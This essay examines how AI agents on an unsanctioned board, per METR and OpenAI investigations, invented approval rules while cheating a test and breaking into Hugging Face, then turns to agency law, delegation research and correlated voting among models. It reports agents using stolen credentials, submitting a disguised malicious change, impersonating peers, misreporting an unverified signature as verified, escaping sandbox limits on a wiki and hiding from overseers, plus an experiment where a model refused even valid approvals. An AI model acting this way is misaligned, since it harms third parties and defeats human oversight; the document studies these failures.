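Under approval by silence, a proposal passes unless someone objects within a set time. One agent used this rule with some care. Its team had put a file in shared storage as part of a plan to replace a test program with an easier one. The team treated an agent known as B as the file's owner and the only one supposed to write to it. The file vanished, and B did not respond.

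A teammate, D, had a copy. D tested it, then weighed the rule against the loss: "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It noted that the team had wanted to wait, "but consensus GO", and looked for a precedent. Another agent, C, had once waited and then made an emergency replacement. D decided to do the same and to announce a countdown. No one vetoed this, so D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and went back to guarding the file.

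D handled its colleague's absence with some care. It checked its copy, gave notice and followed a practice it could point to, and B approved afterwards. The "consensus GO" is harder to assess because METR does not report which agents had agreed, or whether they had agreed to D's plan or to something earlier. Everyone whose objection D waited for was also part of the same scheme to cheat the test. OpenAI had the best claim to object to the file, but it didn't know about the countdown.

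Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a proposal with higher stakes. Nobody answered, and the agent went ahead. Silence is evidence of agreement only if the agents who might object have read the proposal. Agents saw new messages when they checked for them, and by the evening of 9 July the board's main list was already 14 megabytes, more than twice the length of Shakespeare's complete works. METR doesn't give the length of D's countdown, so D's peers may also have had little chance to object.

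An agent that obtained credentials for a cloud computing service made no proposal. In METR's paraphrase, it observed that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It apparently concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to, though METR is unsure whether it read that last step correctly.

A hold keeps agents from interfering with each other's work, but the absence of a hold doesn't authorize an agent to use someone else's credentials. The agent needed permission from the owner of the credentials, but it only checked whether its peers had forbidden the step.

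### The email that nobody sent

During the search for restricted data, an agent realised that it could send email from a machine the agents had broken into. It considered writing politely to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but wondered whether that was appropriate, since the message might count as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away). It asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". A peer vetoed the email, judging that it would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering. The first agent wrote, "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

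The veto prevented a wrong, and the objector needed no special standing to issue it, because an agent cannot exceed its mandate by refraining from something it had no right to do. A peer's consent would not have given the sender the right to write, but the sender might well have gone ahead after receiving it. By offering "consent or veto", the sender treated both answers as equally within a peer's power.

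The agents' scruples were also oddly narrow. METR points out that they were already using a machine they had broken into, and that the objector probably took part in the attack. The sender's notes identify the objector as 38148C. METR uses the name 38148c for the agent that found working credentials for Hugging Face and then a way to extract data from its servers, so the objector may be that agent. In OpenAI's version of the reply, the objector told the sender not to write "without explicit consent", but didn't say whose consent was needed.

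### Signed orders

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On the morning of 13 July one agent confessed that it had impersonated a peer by mistake and set off an action the peer had not asked for. CDA23, an important coordinator that day, then announced that any future GO would need a signature. It posted a public key, which lets others check that a message was signed with the matching private key. Eighteen more agents posted keys within about two hours and twenty minutes. By the end of the day METR could verify 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents, including 90 messages from CDA23.

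The signatures were a sensible way to guard against impersonation. They can show that the same agent wrote two messages, but not that it was entitled to give an order. In a company's signing system, someone authorized to assign keys normally ties each one to a person and a job. On the board, as METR notes, the only basis for an identity was the agent's own first claim to it.

Agents did not always verify signatures, either. One did so before it replied "YES authorize". Another asked itself whether to verify a signature, apparently ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Anyone who read that report later would have assumed the signature had been verified.

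### Giving up a run for the collective

Some experiments put an agent's own task at risk to get information that only other agents could use. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run these experiments. Recruiters could also press agents that had already seen their flag by telling them they had nothing to lose. These agents called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them.

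An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in the experiment. "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," it wrote. Later it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent reminded KAM1196A that it was poisoned, said the result would save "hundreds", and asked it to honour its commitment. It reasoned that "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise, though METR isn't certain it went through with the experiment.

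The agent plainly described the group as an authority when it wrote "We should obey collective", but it also appealed to fairness, its promise and the total benefit, any of which might have been enough to persuade it. EARLY[big], which still had a very large budget, also hesitated until others posted "SACRIFICE FINAL NOW". It then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". This reasoning relied on the mistaken belief about the scorer, so the agent may have given up a run that it could still have passed.

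Agents could also back out. Agent 49903, which first proposed one type of these experiments, prepared its own version but then judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its task. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

### Did perceived authority move the agents?

If belief in the board's authority drove the attack, agents should often have mentioned orders when they reasoned about joining it. METR had AI analysts label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, allowing several reasons per agent.

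| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Only a quarter cited an assignment or a division of labour. The analysts also identified each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30 per cent. That leaves about a tenth for everything else, including orders. Participation was at about 20 per cent until an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and then climbed above 90 per cent. Both the motives and the timing suggest that most of the agents joined because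 they saw an opportunity. However, METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and stated reasons are weaker evidence than an experiment that gave some agents an assignment and others none.

Authority may have worked less directly. A new arrival could pick up from its peers on the board the belief that the scorer was strict and that a correct flag would not be enough. It would then cite the scorer as its own reason for joining. Some agents also took their cue from what the rest were doing, which is closer to copying than to obeying. One admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

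The best evidence that authority mattered comes from an agent that paused until a peer told it to continue. According to OpenAI, the agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's system when it wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and that its instructions covered only the test program. After it paused, a peer posted GO, with a deadline of six minutes. "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" the agent wrote, and it carried on, though the deadline may have influenced it as much as the GO did. The agent had correctly identified the limits of its instructions, but then accepted permission from a peer that had no power to widen them.

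Some agents who read the board refused to join the break-in. One called it "clearly unethical" and another wrote "We should not." METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did, so these refusals were exceptions. They still show that the board's messages did not compel anyone.

Training could explain much of the obedience, whether or not the agents believed anyone was in charge. In a longer technical report, OpenAI says that it trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and that some of this training happened while earlier unsanctioned boards were running. In an approved group of agents, an assignment from a peer usually comes from a user's request, so it makes sense for an agent to accept it. An agent with that habit might also accept assignments on the board.

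The two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent with a general habit of cooperating should help any peer that asks, whereas an agent that believes in the board's authority should favour owners, coordinators and signed messages. METR did not investigate the effects of training, and neither it nor OpenAI compared how agents treated the same request from peers with and without titles.

### Reporting to the board instead of to a person

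METR searched its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to the cheating or the break-in. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. One considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided this was not its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user." METR saw no agent look for another way to reach someone.

Some agents reported problems to the board instead of to a person. One saw a private key in a log and asked its peers to contain the exposure urgently. METR reads such cases as a sign that agents considered the board a reasonable authority. That may be right, but the board was also the only channel many of them knew, and each may have left it to another agent to alert a person (diffusion of responsibility). The evidence for METR's reading would be stronger if agents that could easily page a person had still gone to the board.

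The board's approval also influenced the investigation. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of its material. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. A second AI analyst reviewed the first analyst's account and suggested that it might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the board. METR found no sign that the second analyst was lying. It had counted the approval of other intruding agents in the agent's favour, and a hurried investigator who relied on its summary might have done the same.

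### How much the records establish

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. They made errors that METR took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR warns that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. METR also ran a search for team structures and coordination, but didn't have time to read much of the results. The evidence for the rules therefore consists of episodes and message counts. It is good evidence that agents made these rules and sometimes followed them, but it doesn't show how often they respected a HOLD or heeded a VETO.

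OpenAI's reports agree with METR on the main points. The technical report describes a protocol that let agents direct messages, share files and "resolve conflicting actions among agents". This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been independent, because both organisations worked from OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings.

### The wiki board

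A second board came to light on 4 September 2026. Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, reported about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts ran from late May to early July. The agents had to answer timed questions by searching the web, which they could read but were not supposed to write to. They used the wiki to swap answers and ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names. The researchers think this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two episodes were unrelated.

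The researchers' preliminary findings include nothing like a HOLD or a VETO, but the wiki agents did adapt to one another and to the site. One noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" that would last longer. Some posts discussed how to impersonate the wiki's moderators, which would have meant using authority that people had actually granted.

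The agents' work may explain the difference, though this is only a guess. Agents that share answers seldom get in each other's way, whereas the agents on the July board were changing the same files and needed some way to take turns. The researchers had the wiki agents' posts but not their reasoning, so even if they found a rule there, they would have trouble telling whether any agent obeyed it. More boards may turn up for comparison, since Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported within a week that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered.

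## Tracing a decision back to a person

To find out whether a decision had a mandate, an investigator starts from the action and asks at each step who gave permission. The trail ends either at a person entitled to give it or at a step where nobody was entitled to. When an agent on the July board accepted a peer's GO, an investigator could trace the approval only as far as that peer. Lawyers have long traced permission this way, because people have always acted through employees, brokers and managers, some of whom exceeded their authority.

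### What the principal said and did

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the rules that American courts apply when one person acts for another. An agent has *actual authority* if, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal said or did, that the principal wants the action. This authority includes the steps needed to do the job. For example, a caretaker whose landlord asks him to keep a building warm over the winter may order fuel even if the landlord didn't mention it, but he may not sell the boiler.

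In the invented case of the deleted backup, Joan Tully's message listed less drastic ways to make space and told the agents to page her if those weren't enough. A reasonable reader would have paged her rather than delete the backup, even though the agents could argue that deleting it was a step needed to keep payments running.

Under *apparent authority*, if a principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for the principal, the outsider can hold the principal to what that person agrees to. A shop that still lists a former buyer on its website as head of purchasing may have to pay for what he orders from a supplier who didn't know he had left. The shop can still recover its loss from him, since he had no permission to order anything. Similarly, a supplier might be able to enforce an order that Tully's agents placed without her permission.

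An agent may appoint a *subagent* only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The storage agent had read only the coordinator's summary, "keep the service up, free space as needed", and its vote was fairly reasonable given that wording. But the coordinator didn't have such broad permission to pass on. The chain of authority from Tully to the deletion therefore breaks at the summary, before any agent voted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, identifies the translation from what the principal meant to what the agent understood as one of the first places where delegation can fail.

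*Ratification* is a principal's approval, after the fact, of something an agent did without authority. Courts then treat the act as if the agent had been authorized all along. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefits, but generally isn't bound by a ratification made without knowing important facts. Suppose Tully reads "Old backup deleted to free space" on Monday and replies "fine". She doesn't know about the finance team's note, or that nobody looked for another copy, so she could fairly withdraw her approval when she finds out. She also can't ratify on the finance team's behalf something she had no power to allow.

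If a person approves on Monday what agents did at 2:14 on Sunday morning, that shows the person took responsibility on Monday, not that the agents had permission when they acted. This is true even if the person understood what they were approving. An investigator who treats later approval as permission can't distinguish agents that ask first from agents that act and get approval afterward.

### Why saying it, or voting for it, is not enough

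An agent can't give itself authority by claiming to have it. Actual and apparent authority both depend on the principal's conduct; otherwise, a swindler could bind a company just by claiming to act for it.

Relayed approvals are harder, as two English cases show. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a chartering manager claimed his company had approved a three-year ship charter. It hadn't, and the other side knew he couldn't agree to such a deal alone. The House of Lords refused to hold the company to the charter. In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a branch manager told a customer that the bank had approved a loan. The customer knew he couldn't approve it himself, but the Court of Appeal still held the bank to what he said. It reasoned that customers would expect someone in his position to pass on head office's decisions.

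The two rulings are hard to reconcile, but in both the judges looked for something the company had done to make the messenger believable. By that test, a coordinator's message that "Tully approved this" carries weight if Tully arranged for her approvals to come through the coordinator. The coordinator's own assurance that she made this arrangement doesn't count.

Votes fail for the same reason. Suppose none of a shop's five cashiers may refund more than 50 dollars, and all five vote to refund 200. They agree that the refund is a good idea, but none of them has the power to give it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that produce documents, images and software, warns that "a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make", and the same can be true of a group of models that agree.

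Groups often have powers that none of their members has. A jury can convict although no juror can, and many companies require two directors to sign a large cheque. In these cases a law or the company's rules gave the power to the members acting together. So an agents' council doesn't lack a power merely because its members lacked it individually. It depends on who gave the council the power. For Tully's operations council, it was the coordinator, who did so by writing a heading in a file.

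### What changes when the agent is software

All this applies to AI agents only by analogy. In the Restatement, agents are persons, and the commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, likewise says that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so the rule about appointing subagents does not govern an AI agent that creates another. It adds that the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to AI agents, since software can create subagents faster than any principal could review them. It would have the principal state in a legal instrument, before any subagent exists, whether and how far the agent may delegate.

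The same work considers an approval given over Slack, a workplace chat service. The approval immediately changes what the software lets the agent access, but its legal effect is uncertain at the time. For example, a manager who types "go ahead" may have given the agent access to a database without settling whether the company consented to anything.

Treating the agent as a tool can also make a company liable for a decision that nobody there permitted. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company may therefore still have to pay even if it explains what went wrong by showing that its agents had no mandate.

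A decision is hardest to trace to a person when agents from several companies contributed to it. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, describes an agent built by one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. If the harm comes from how the three interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The business that deployed the first agent may not know the other two agents took part. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authorisation breaks here, because no human chose this combination of agents. She wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, listing the agent that acted, its developer, its instructions and its output.

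The record would be useful, but the chain may not be as broken as she suggests. Somebody connected the first agent to a service that let it hire other agents, much as a firm might let an office manager hire contractors. That permission could well cover contractors the owner has never heard of. Without a record, though, nobody can check whether a particular job stayed within the permission.

### Permission for a rule instead of an act

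A trail can lead to a person who never saw the decision, because one mandate may cover a thousand future actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than each action, and it gives this a formal version, the "delegation envelope". An action *a* lies within the envelope if it passes four tests:

σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*)

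Roughly, an action is inside the envelope if it passes four tests: it must fit the meaning of the request (σ), have the required evidence behind it (ε), follow the required procedure (π) and comply with the institution's rules (ι). An agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must refuse or refer the matter to someone else outside it. Because a model often has to guess whether an action passes, a second version lets it proceed if the probability of passing all four tests is high enough, and more severe actions require a higher probability. For example, moving a log file might require a probability of 90 per cent, and deleting a backup 99.9 per cent.

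The probability in this formula is the probability that the action is allowed, which is easy to confuse with the probability that it is wise. Tully's agents had good reason to think that deleting the backup would free enough space, but none of them estimated how likely she would have been to agree to it.

When one agent passes permission to another, software can ensure that the recipient gets no more than the giver had. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each grant lists a purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and how many more times the holder may delegate. A new grant must lower the number of delegations left and may keep or narrow everything else. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent summarises confidential contracts and may send the results to the user or to an internal system. The coordinator can create a formatting agent that sends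 results only to the user. If the coordinator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software rejects the grant before the formatting agent receives any work. In Tully's case, a similar check on the coordinator's summary would have stopped "free space as needed" from replacing her list, provided someone had first put the list in a form that software can compare.

### What developers tell their models about relayed approvals

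The companies that train models also give them rules about whom to obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions a model should follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, gave tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. A message from another agent often reaches a model in one of these forms, for example when the model opens a shared file. Under that rule, the model may learn from the message but need not obey it.

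Anthropic's rule is similar. In the January 2026 edition of its constitution, Askell and colleagues write that instructions in sources such as documents and search results should be "treated as information rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them when it decides how to act on what its principals have asked. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are not its principals, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. So a subagent's message "Tully approved the deletion" is a report that an approval exists. Claude can weigh the report, but it would be wise to look for the approval itself before deleting anything permanently.

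Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to be more suspicious of messages that loosen limits than of messages that tighten them. If a user's message includes unverified text presented as coming from the business that runs the product, Claude should give that text only the trust it would give the user. But if the text is a request to be more careful, Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user asked. For agents on a message board, this would make a peer's HOLD much easier to accept than a peer's GO.

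A storage agent that trusts its coordinator's summary is following these rules, because the coordinator counts as its principal, but it can still act well outside what Tully allowed. It may have no way to notice, because Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that claims of approval can lose their "unverified" label as models summarise them, which makes later approval more likely.

### Who can speak, who can approve, who can act

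Tracing a decision is easier if one separates three things that people often confuse: which agents can send messages to which others, which groups of signers can approve an action, and which agents can ask a tool to carry it out. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate graph for each.

| Question | A 100-dollar expense claim | Tully's backup |
|---|---|---|
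| Who can send messages to whom? | An assistant can forward a manager's approval | The coordinator can message the other two agents |
| Whose approval is enough? | One manager, or two out of three | The finance team's, or that of someone entitled to act for it |
| Who can make it happen? | An agent that can call the payment tool, if the tool accepts the approval | The storage agent, with no check |

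The operations council's vote belongs in the first row because it consisted only of messages, though it looked like something from the second row. It had an effect because the storage agent had access to the disk.

From the second graph, Zhu and colleagues derive a number, the *authority cut*. Let *Q* stand for any group of signers whose joint approval is enough for an action *x*. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

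κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|

It gives the number of signers that an attacker must control to get a false claim approved.

Suppose the company's records show that nobody approved the expense claim. Before paying, the payment tool checks that the signatures refer to this claim and this payment, that they are recent, and that they come from a sufficient group. If one particular manager's signature is enough, the cut is one, and an attacker who controls that manager's key gets the 100 dollars. If the company requires any two of managers A, B and C, the cut is two. An attacker with only A's key gets nothing, even by signing twice, because the tool counts each signer once, but an attacker with both A's and B's keys gets the money. The tool cannot check whether the claim itself is true.

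A cut also requires that someone with the authority to decide whose signatures count has done so. Nobody had decided this for the signed orders on the July board.

### Three signers that are copies of one model

If three copies of one model replace the three managers, the rule still requires two signatures out of three, and the formula still gives a cut of two. But the formula assumes that each signer controls its own key and that an honest signer doesn't endorse an unsupported claim. If all three keys are stored in one account, anyone who breaks into it can produce all three signatures.

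Separate keys don't solve the whole problem. Suppose a convincing fake receipt fools any given signer 10 per cent of the time. If the signers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two fall for it is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Three copies that read the same receipt under the same instructions will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always agree, the chance is 10 per cent, which is what a single signer would have given. The attacker has to find one receipt that fools one model. If the copies behave as one half the time and independently the other half, the chance is 6.4 per cent.

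These figures are calculated from invented numbers. Zhu and colleagues did not test copies of one model as signers, and real copies will fall somewhere between the extremes. Making the signers more different would improve the odds, but it wouldn't give them authority. Even three excellent, independent models have authority over the 100 dollars only because someone entitled to spend the company's money adopted the two-of-three rule.

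### How models treated approvals that were not valid

Zhu and colleagues tested models on invented tasks in which a message said that someone had approved an action. Each task had two versions with the same message but different hidden records, so the approval was real in one and false in the other. The model couldn't tell which version it had. It could ask for the protected action, take a safe step such as seeking confirmation, or do nothing.

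In one experiment with 48 tasks, the approval came with an invalid proof, such as an outdated one. The table gives the results for the 240 trials per model in which the approval was also false.

| Model | Asked for the action | Action went through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The results in the last column are due to a fixed piece of software, not the models. It checked each proof, and its design guaranteed that it would reject every invalid one. The experiment is still informative because the two columns describe the same trials. A log of completed payments would make the four models look equally careful, although two of them tried to pay in more than half of the cases. After the software refused all 257 requests, the researchers showed the models the true record, and each time the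 model chose a safe step.

Labels about where an approval came from changed how willing some models were to act, but gave them no means of telling a real approval from a false one. In a separate set of 60 tasks, Llama asked for the action in 98.3 per cent of false cases when the claim was unsigned. Adding a verified identity made no difference, but a label that was stale or outside its scope reduced the figure to 46.7 per cent. Nemotron's rate fell from 50 per cent with an unsigned claim to zero with a verified identity, the reverse of what one would expect. It rose to 83.3 per cent when the researchers added technical details that conferred no authority. Claude never asked for the action, even when the approval was real.

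Zhu and colleagues found that the path a message took through other agents mattered little as long as its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, changing the path had effects ranging from a 33-point fall in the rate of wrongly completed actions for GPT-5.4 to a 7-point rise for Llama. These figures cover the only approval rule that the paper plots. An investigator can therefore learn more by comparing the wording that left the first agent with the wording that reached the last than by counting the agents in between.

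Strict approval rules can also stop legitimate work. In another experiment, with a two-of-three rule, Claude asked for the action in only 0.8 per cent of cases where it was justified. All these tasks were artificial, and some experiments excluded models that failed preliminary checks, so the percentages don't show how often agents act on bad approvals in real companies.

### Measuring who can act in a particular configuration

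The software check protects the 100 dollars only if every route to the money passes through it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for other routes. It lists 599 outcomes that matter, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome, it finds the groups of participants, human or AI, that can bring it about together but would fail if any one member were missing.

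The banking example has three versions. In the first, a case handler has no access to payments, so no group can compensate a client. In the second, the handler can pay directly, so the handler alone is a sufficient group. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, so the smallest sufficient group is the two of them.

For each configuration of a system, Chen and colleagues then compute the share of the 599 outcomes it can bring about and the average size of the smallest group needed. They applied this to 13 configurations of three programming agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. Some of the results are below, with the number of outcomes that need the user's participation.

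| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Average smallest group | Outcomes that need the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 279 |
| Codex, a model approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" | 552 | 1.013 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" with model review | 552 | 1.993 | 7 |
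| OpenCode, build or plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0 |

When Codex asks for approval, it can produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so the average number of participants per outcome is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.467. Full access adds only two outcomes, but its main effect is to remove the need for the user, raising the share of outcomes that Codex can produce alone from 53 to 100 per cent.

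The averages count review by a model the same as review by a person, which is a mistake when tracing a decision back to a person. Gemini's "Yolo" setting with model review scores higher than its default setting, 1.993 against 1.857, although the user has to confirm 7 outcomes under "Yolo" and 473 under the default. A third measure shows this difference. Each participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one partner, ⅓ if it needs two, and so on, averaged over all 599 outcomes. The user scores 0.395 under Gemini's default setting and 0.004 under "Yolo" with model review.

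Names of settings can mislead too. OpenCode's "plan" setting stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent can still run commands that change files or pass the job to another agent that can edit them. As a result, "plan" allows the same 537 outcomes as "build".

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks, either. When Codex creates a child agent, the child can do everything its parent can, and each can act without the other. Chen and colleagues call this replication. They contrast it with separation, where an added participant has to take part before anything happens. Tully's council replicated authority in this sense, since the storage agent could have deleted the backup without a single vote. But Chen and colleagues use "authority" to mean what participants in a system can do. Their method would correctly record that the storage agent could delete the backup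 alone, but an investigator would still have to read Tully's message to find out whether the agent was allowed to.

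## Testing whether a vote or debate adds evidence

The 3–0 vote may have been good evidence that deleting the backup was safe, even though it didn't give Joan Tully's agents permission to do it. An owner considering setting up a council needs to know how good such evidence usually is, and so does an investigator deciding whether agents without a mandate were at least careful.

### Why several agents might beat one

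An owner who never lets agents vote gives up an inexpensive way to catch errors. A lone agent may misread a date or skip a line of its instructions. If two more agents answer the same question separately, they probably won't make the same mistake, and a majority vote will correct it. Even copies of one model can correct each other this way, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites an early test in which researchers asked a model the same question many times and kept the most common answer. This raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

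The mathematical version of this argument is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the theorem assumes an odd number of voters and two options, one of them right. It also assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right option, and that the voters are independent, meaning they don't influence one another and no common outside factor sways them. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases as more voters join, approaching 100 per cent.

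Suppose five agents vote on whether a backup has a second copy somewhere, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. A majority of five agents is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 would be right about 98 per cent.

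A unanimous vote should be even more convincing. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, one compares the chance that all five agents are right with the chance that all five are wrong:

0.7⁵ / 0.3⁵ = 0.16807 / 0.00243 ≈ 69

If each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, one agent's vote favours its answer by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Each further vote on the same side multiplies the odds by 2.3, so a 5–0 vote favours the answer by about 69 to 1. A vote on the other side divides the odds by 2.3, so a 3–2 vote gives no more evidence than one agent's vote.

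### When the agents copy one judgement

Now suppose that in 60 per cent of cases all five agents repeat one shared judgement, perhaps because they all rely on the same summary. The shared judgement is right 70 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent of cases the agents judge independently, as before. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time, so testing them one by one would reveal nothing. But the majority is now right in

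0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755

or 75.5 per cent of cases, and the odds after a 5–0 vote are

(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.16807) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.00243) = 0.487 / 0.181 ≈ 2.7

A unanimous vote now gives odds of only 2.7 to 1, down from 69 to 1, which is barely better than asking one agent. Adding more agents won't fix this. Even with a million of them, the shared judgement would still be wrong in 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, of cases, so the majority could be right at most 82 per cent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the error rate of a very large group cannot fall below the probability that something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

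In this example a 4–1 vote is better evidence than a 5–0 vote. The agents can split only when they have judged independently, so a 4–1 vote keeps its full value as evidence, which is (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1. Real agents don't switch so cleanly between copying and judging independently, but too little disagreement across a record of votes is still a warning sign of copying. Five independent agents of this quality would be unanimous about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the copying agents.

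Independent voters disagree more than most people expect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. If a council's log shows thirty unanimous votes in a row and the questions were not easy, the council was probably recording one judgement several times.

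### How often models make the same mistakes

The 60 per cent in the example is invented, but researchers have measured how far real models' errors go together. They often convert the result into an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. In the copying example ρ is 0.6, so five agents count as 5 / 3.4, or about one and a half. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

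In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The three models were right 92 per cent of the time on average. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, close to the invented figure, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent voters. Their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, so adding two models to an average one raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

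*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with older models. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. These figures may be somewhat harsh on the models, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences that people read differently. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore have been defensible readings.

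Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

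That last comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers. An owner who doesn't know which model is best might reasonably prefer a vote, and in Hossain and colleagues' tests the majority usually did at least slightly better than the average judge. But once a model has a clearly better record on that kind of question, it is a mistake to let weaker models outvote it.

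Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models shared with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The paper also found that accurate models share more of their errors than inaccurate ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

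When Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker open models to six frontier models, the group's errors became more independent, raising the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made too many mistakes for this to help much. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent of the three-model panel.

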